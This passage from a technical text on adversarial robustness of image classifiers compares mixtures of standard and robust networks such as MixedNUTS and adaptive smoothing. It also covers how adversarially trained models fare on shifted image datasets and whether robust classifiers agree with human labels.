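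### Mixing a standard and a robust network

Another way to reduce the cost is to combine two finished networks. Bai, Anderson and colleagues average the probabilities of an accurate standard network $g$ and a robust network $h$:

$$\text{mixed probability of class } i = (1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x), \qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6. On an unmodified picture, the robust network gives 0.5 to a wrong label and 0.4 to the correct one, while the standard network gives 1 to the correct label. The mixture gives 0.64 to the correct label and 0.30 to the wrong one, so adding the standard network's output corrects the robust network's mistake.

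On an attacked image, the standard network assigns probability 1 to a wrong label, while the robust network assigns 0.85 to the correct label and 0.05 to that wrong one. A mixture with weight $\alpha = 0.6$ on the robust network assigns 0.51 to the correct label and 0.43 to the wrong one, so the attack fails. The standard network can add at most $1-\alpha$ to a wrong label's probability, so the correct label wins whenever its lead in the robust network is larger than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, here about 0.67.

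This works because robust networks tend to be more confident in correct answers, even under attack, than in wrong answers on ordinary pictures. Adaptive smoothing, by Bai, Anderson and colleagues, adds a third network that checks for signs of an attack and adjusts $\alpha$ for each picture.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) drops the third network and instead exaggerates the differences in confidence. It rescales the robust network's logits, pushes small ones towards zero and raises the rest to a power, which widens large margins and narrows small ones. It uses only the predicted label from the standard network. On CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ is set to 0.999, so this label decides the outcome only when the robust network's top classes are almost exactly tied. The settings are chosen without training, using one set of attacks on the robust network and a quick search.

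The table compares the mixtures with the robust network used in MixedNUTS. All the robust accuracies were measured against AutoAttack or a version of it adapted to the mixture, with perturbations of up to 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust network alone | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| | MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 69.71 |
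| | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23 | 68.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust network alone | 75.22 | 42.67 |
| | MixedNUTS | 83.08 | 41.80 |
| | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21 | 38.72 |
| ImageNet | Robust network alone | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| | MixedNUTS | 81.48 | 58.50 |

Adaptive smoothing uses the same robust network as MixedNUTS on CIFAR-100 but a different one on CIFAR-10. The standard networks in MixedNUTS have clean accuracies of 98.50%, 91.38% and 86.18% on the three datasets, and AutoAttack reduces all three to zero.

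On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raises clean accuracy by 7.9 points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.9 points. The trade-off is worse on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy rises by 1.9 points and robust accuracy falls by 1.4. Any theoretical limit on a single classifier also applies to a mixture, so the robust network in the CIFAR-100 mixture must have been far less accurate than it needed to be for its level of robustness.

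Bai and colleagues also found that, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, mixtures of two TRADES networks offered better combinations of accuracy and robustness than TRADES networks trained with intermediate values of $\beta$. Enlarging the TRADES network to the size of the mixture didn't help, though they suspect the training schedule didn't suit the larger network.

The mixtures need more computation because both networks have to run. MixedNUTS needs about 25% more on CIFAR-10 and 100% more on ImageNet. The mixtures are also harder to attack properly, because reducing the standard network's output to a single label leaves no gradient. Bai, Zhou and colleagues therefore attacked a smooth approximation of the mixture. Also bypassing the transformation of the robust network's logits lowered the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.97% to 41.80%. Without the bypass, Square Attack fooled the mixture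 on 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed, but with it there were no such images. This makes the lower figures fairly credible, although a better attack could still reduce them.

### Pictures that differ from the training set

A robust network might make up for its lower clean accuracy by handling unfamiliar, unattacked images better. Liu and colleagues tested this on seven datasets. ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, ImageNet-V shows them from unusual viewpoints, and ImageNet-A contains difficult but unmodified photographs. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other damage to photographs, while Stylized-ImageNet changes their texture. ImageNet-R contains art and cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

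Each entry in the table gives the result for standard training, then for adversarial training. The figures are accuracies (%), except on ImageNet-C, where the score is based on errors relative to AlexNet's and higher is better.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 17.9 → 9.1 | 25.5 → 15.5 | 13.2 → 12.7 |
| ImageNet-V | 12.5 → 7.5 | 20.2 → 11.8 | 13.3 → 9.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 → 2.6 | 35.8 → 13.1 | 11.4 → 8.9 |
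| ImageNet-C | 23.3 → 15.3 | 45.6 → 39.3 | 34.3 → 36.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4 → 40.3 | 46.6 → 53.5 | 32.8 → 50.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 7.4 → 13.2 | 17.9 → 22.7 | 10.9 → 22.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.0 → 21.8 | 32.4 → 39.3 | 23.7 → 35.7 |

Adversarial training made ResNet-50 and Swin-B worse at recognizing objects from unusual viewpoints and in damaged pictures. ResNet-50's apparent gain on ImageNet-A means little, because that dataset was built from pictures that a standard ResNet-50 gets wrong. Adversarial training mostly helped with pictures in another style. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture, but that this doesn't help them with most other real-world changes.

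Some of the losses reflect lower clean accuracy. A standard VGG-13, with a clean accuracy of 69.6%, scores 10.4% on ObjectNet, close to the robust ResNet-50's 9.1%. On ImageNet-C, the VGG-13 scores 6.0 and the robust ResNet-50 scores 15.3. So adversarial training may help a little with corrupted images at similar clean accuracy, although these two networks also differ in architecture.

ViT-B is the exception, since adversarial training improved its average result. Liu and colleagues suggest that vision transformers have less built-in spatial structure, so the altered pictures serve as useful extra training data. Tsipras and colleagues had similarly found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training pictures. But ordinary pre-training on ImageNet-21K helped ViT-B far more, raising its scores to 27.4% on ObjectNet and 56.8% on ImageNet-R.

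### Agreement with people

Tsipras and colleagues also argued that robust networks learn features closer to those that people use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* describes a demanding test of this idea. The test used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers labeled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

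The four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The test's design partly explains the low average, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers. Exactly one of them therefore agrees with each person, and the four scores must average 50%. The experiment does show that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others, and that each often chose a label that most people rejected.

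Results for 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures, are better evidence. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on the same pictures. The 17 may share some weaknesses with the four classifiers that the researchers used to make the pictures, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary photographs. The pictures were also chosen to make robust networks disagree, so these results can't show whether such networks are closer to people than standard ones are.
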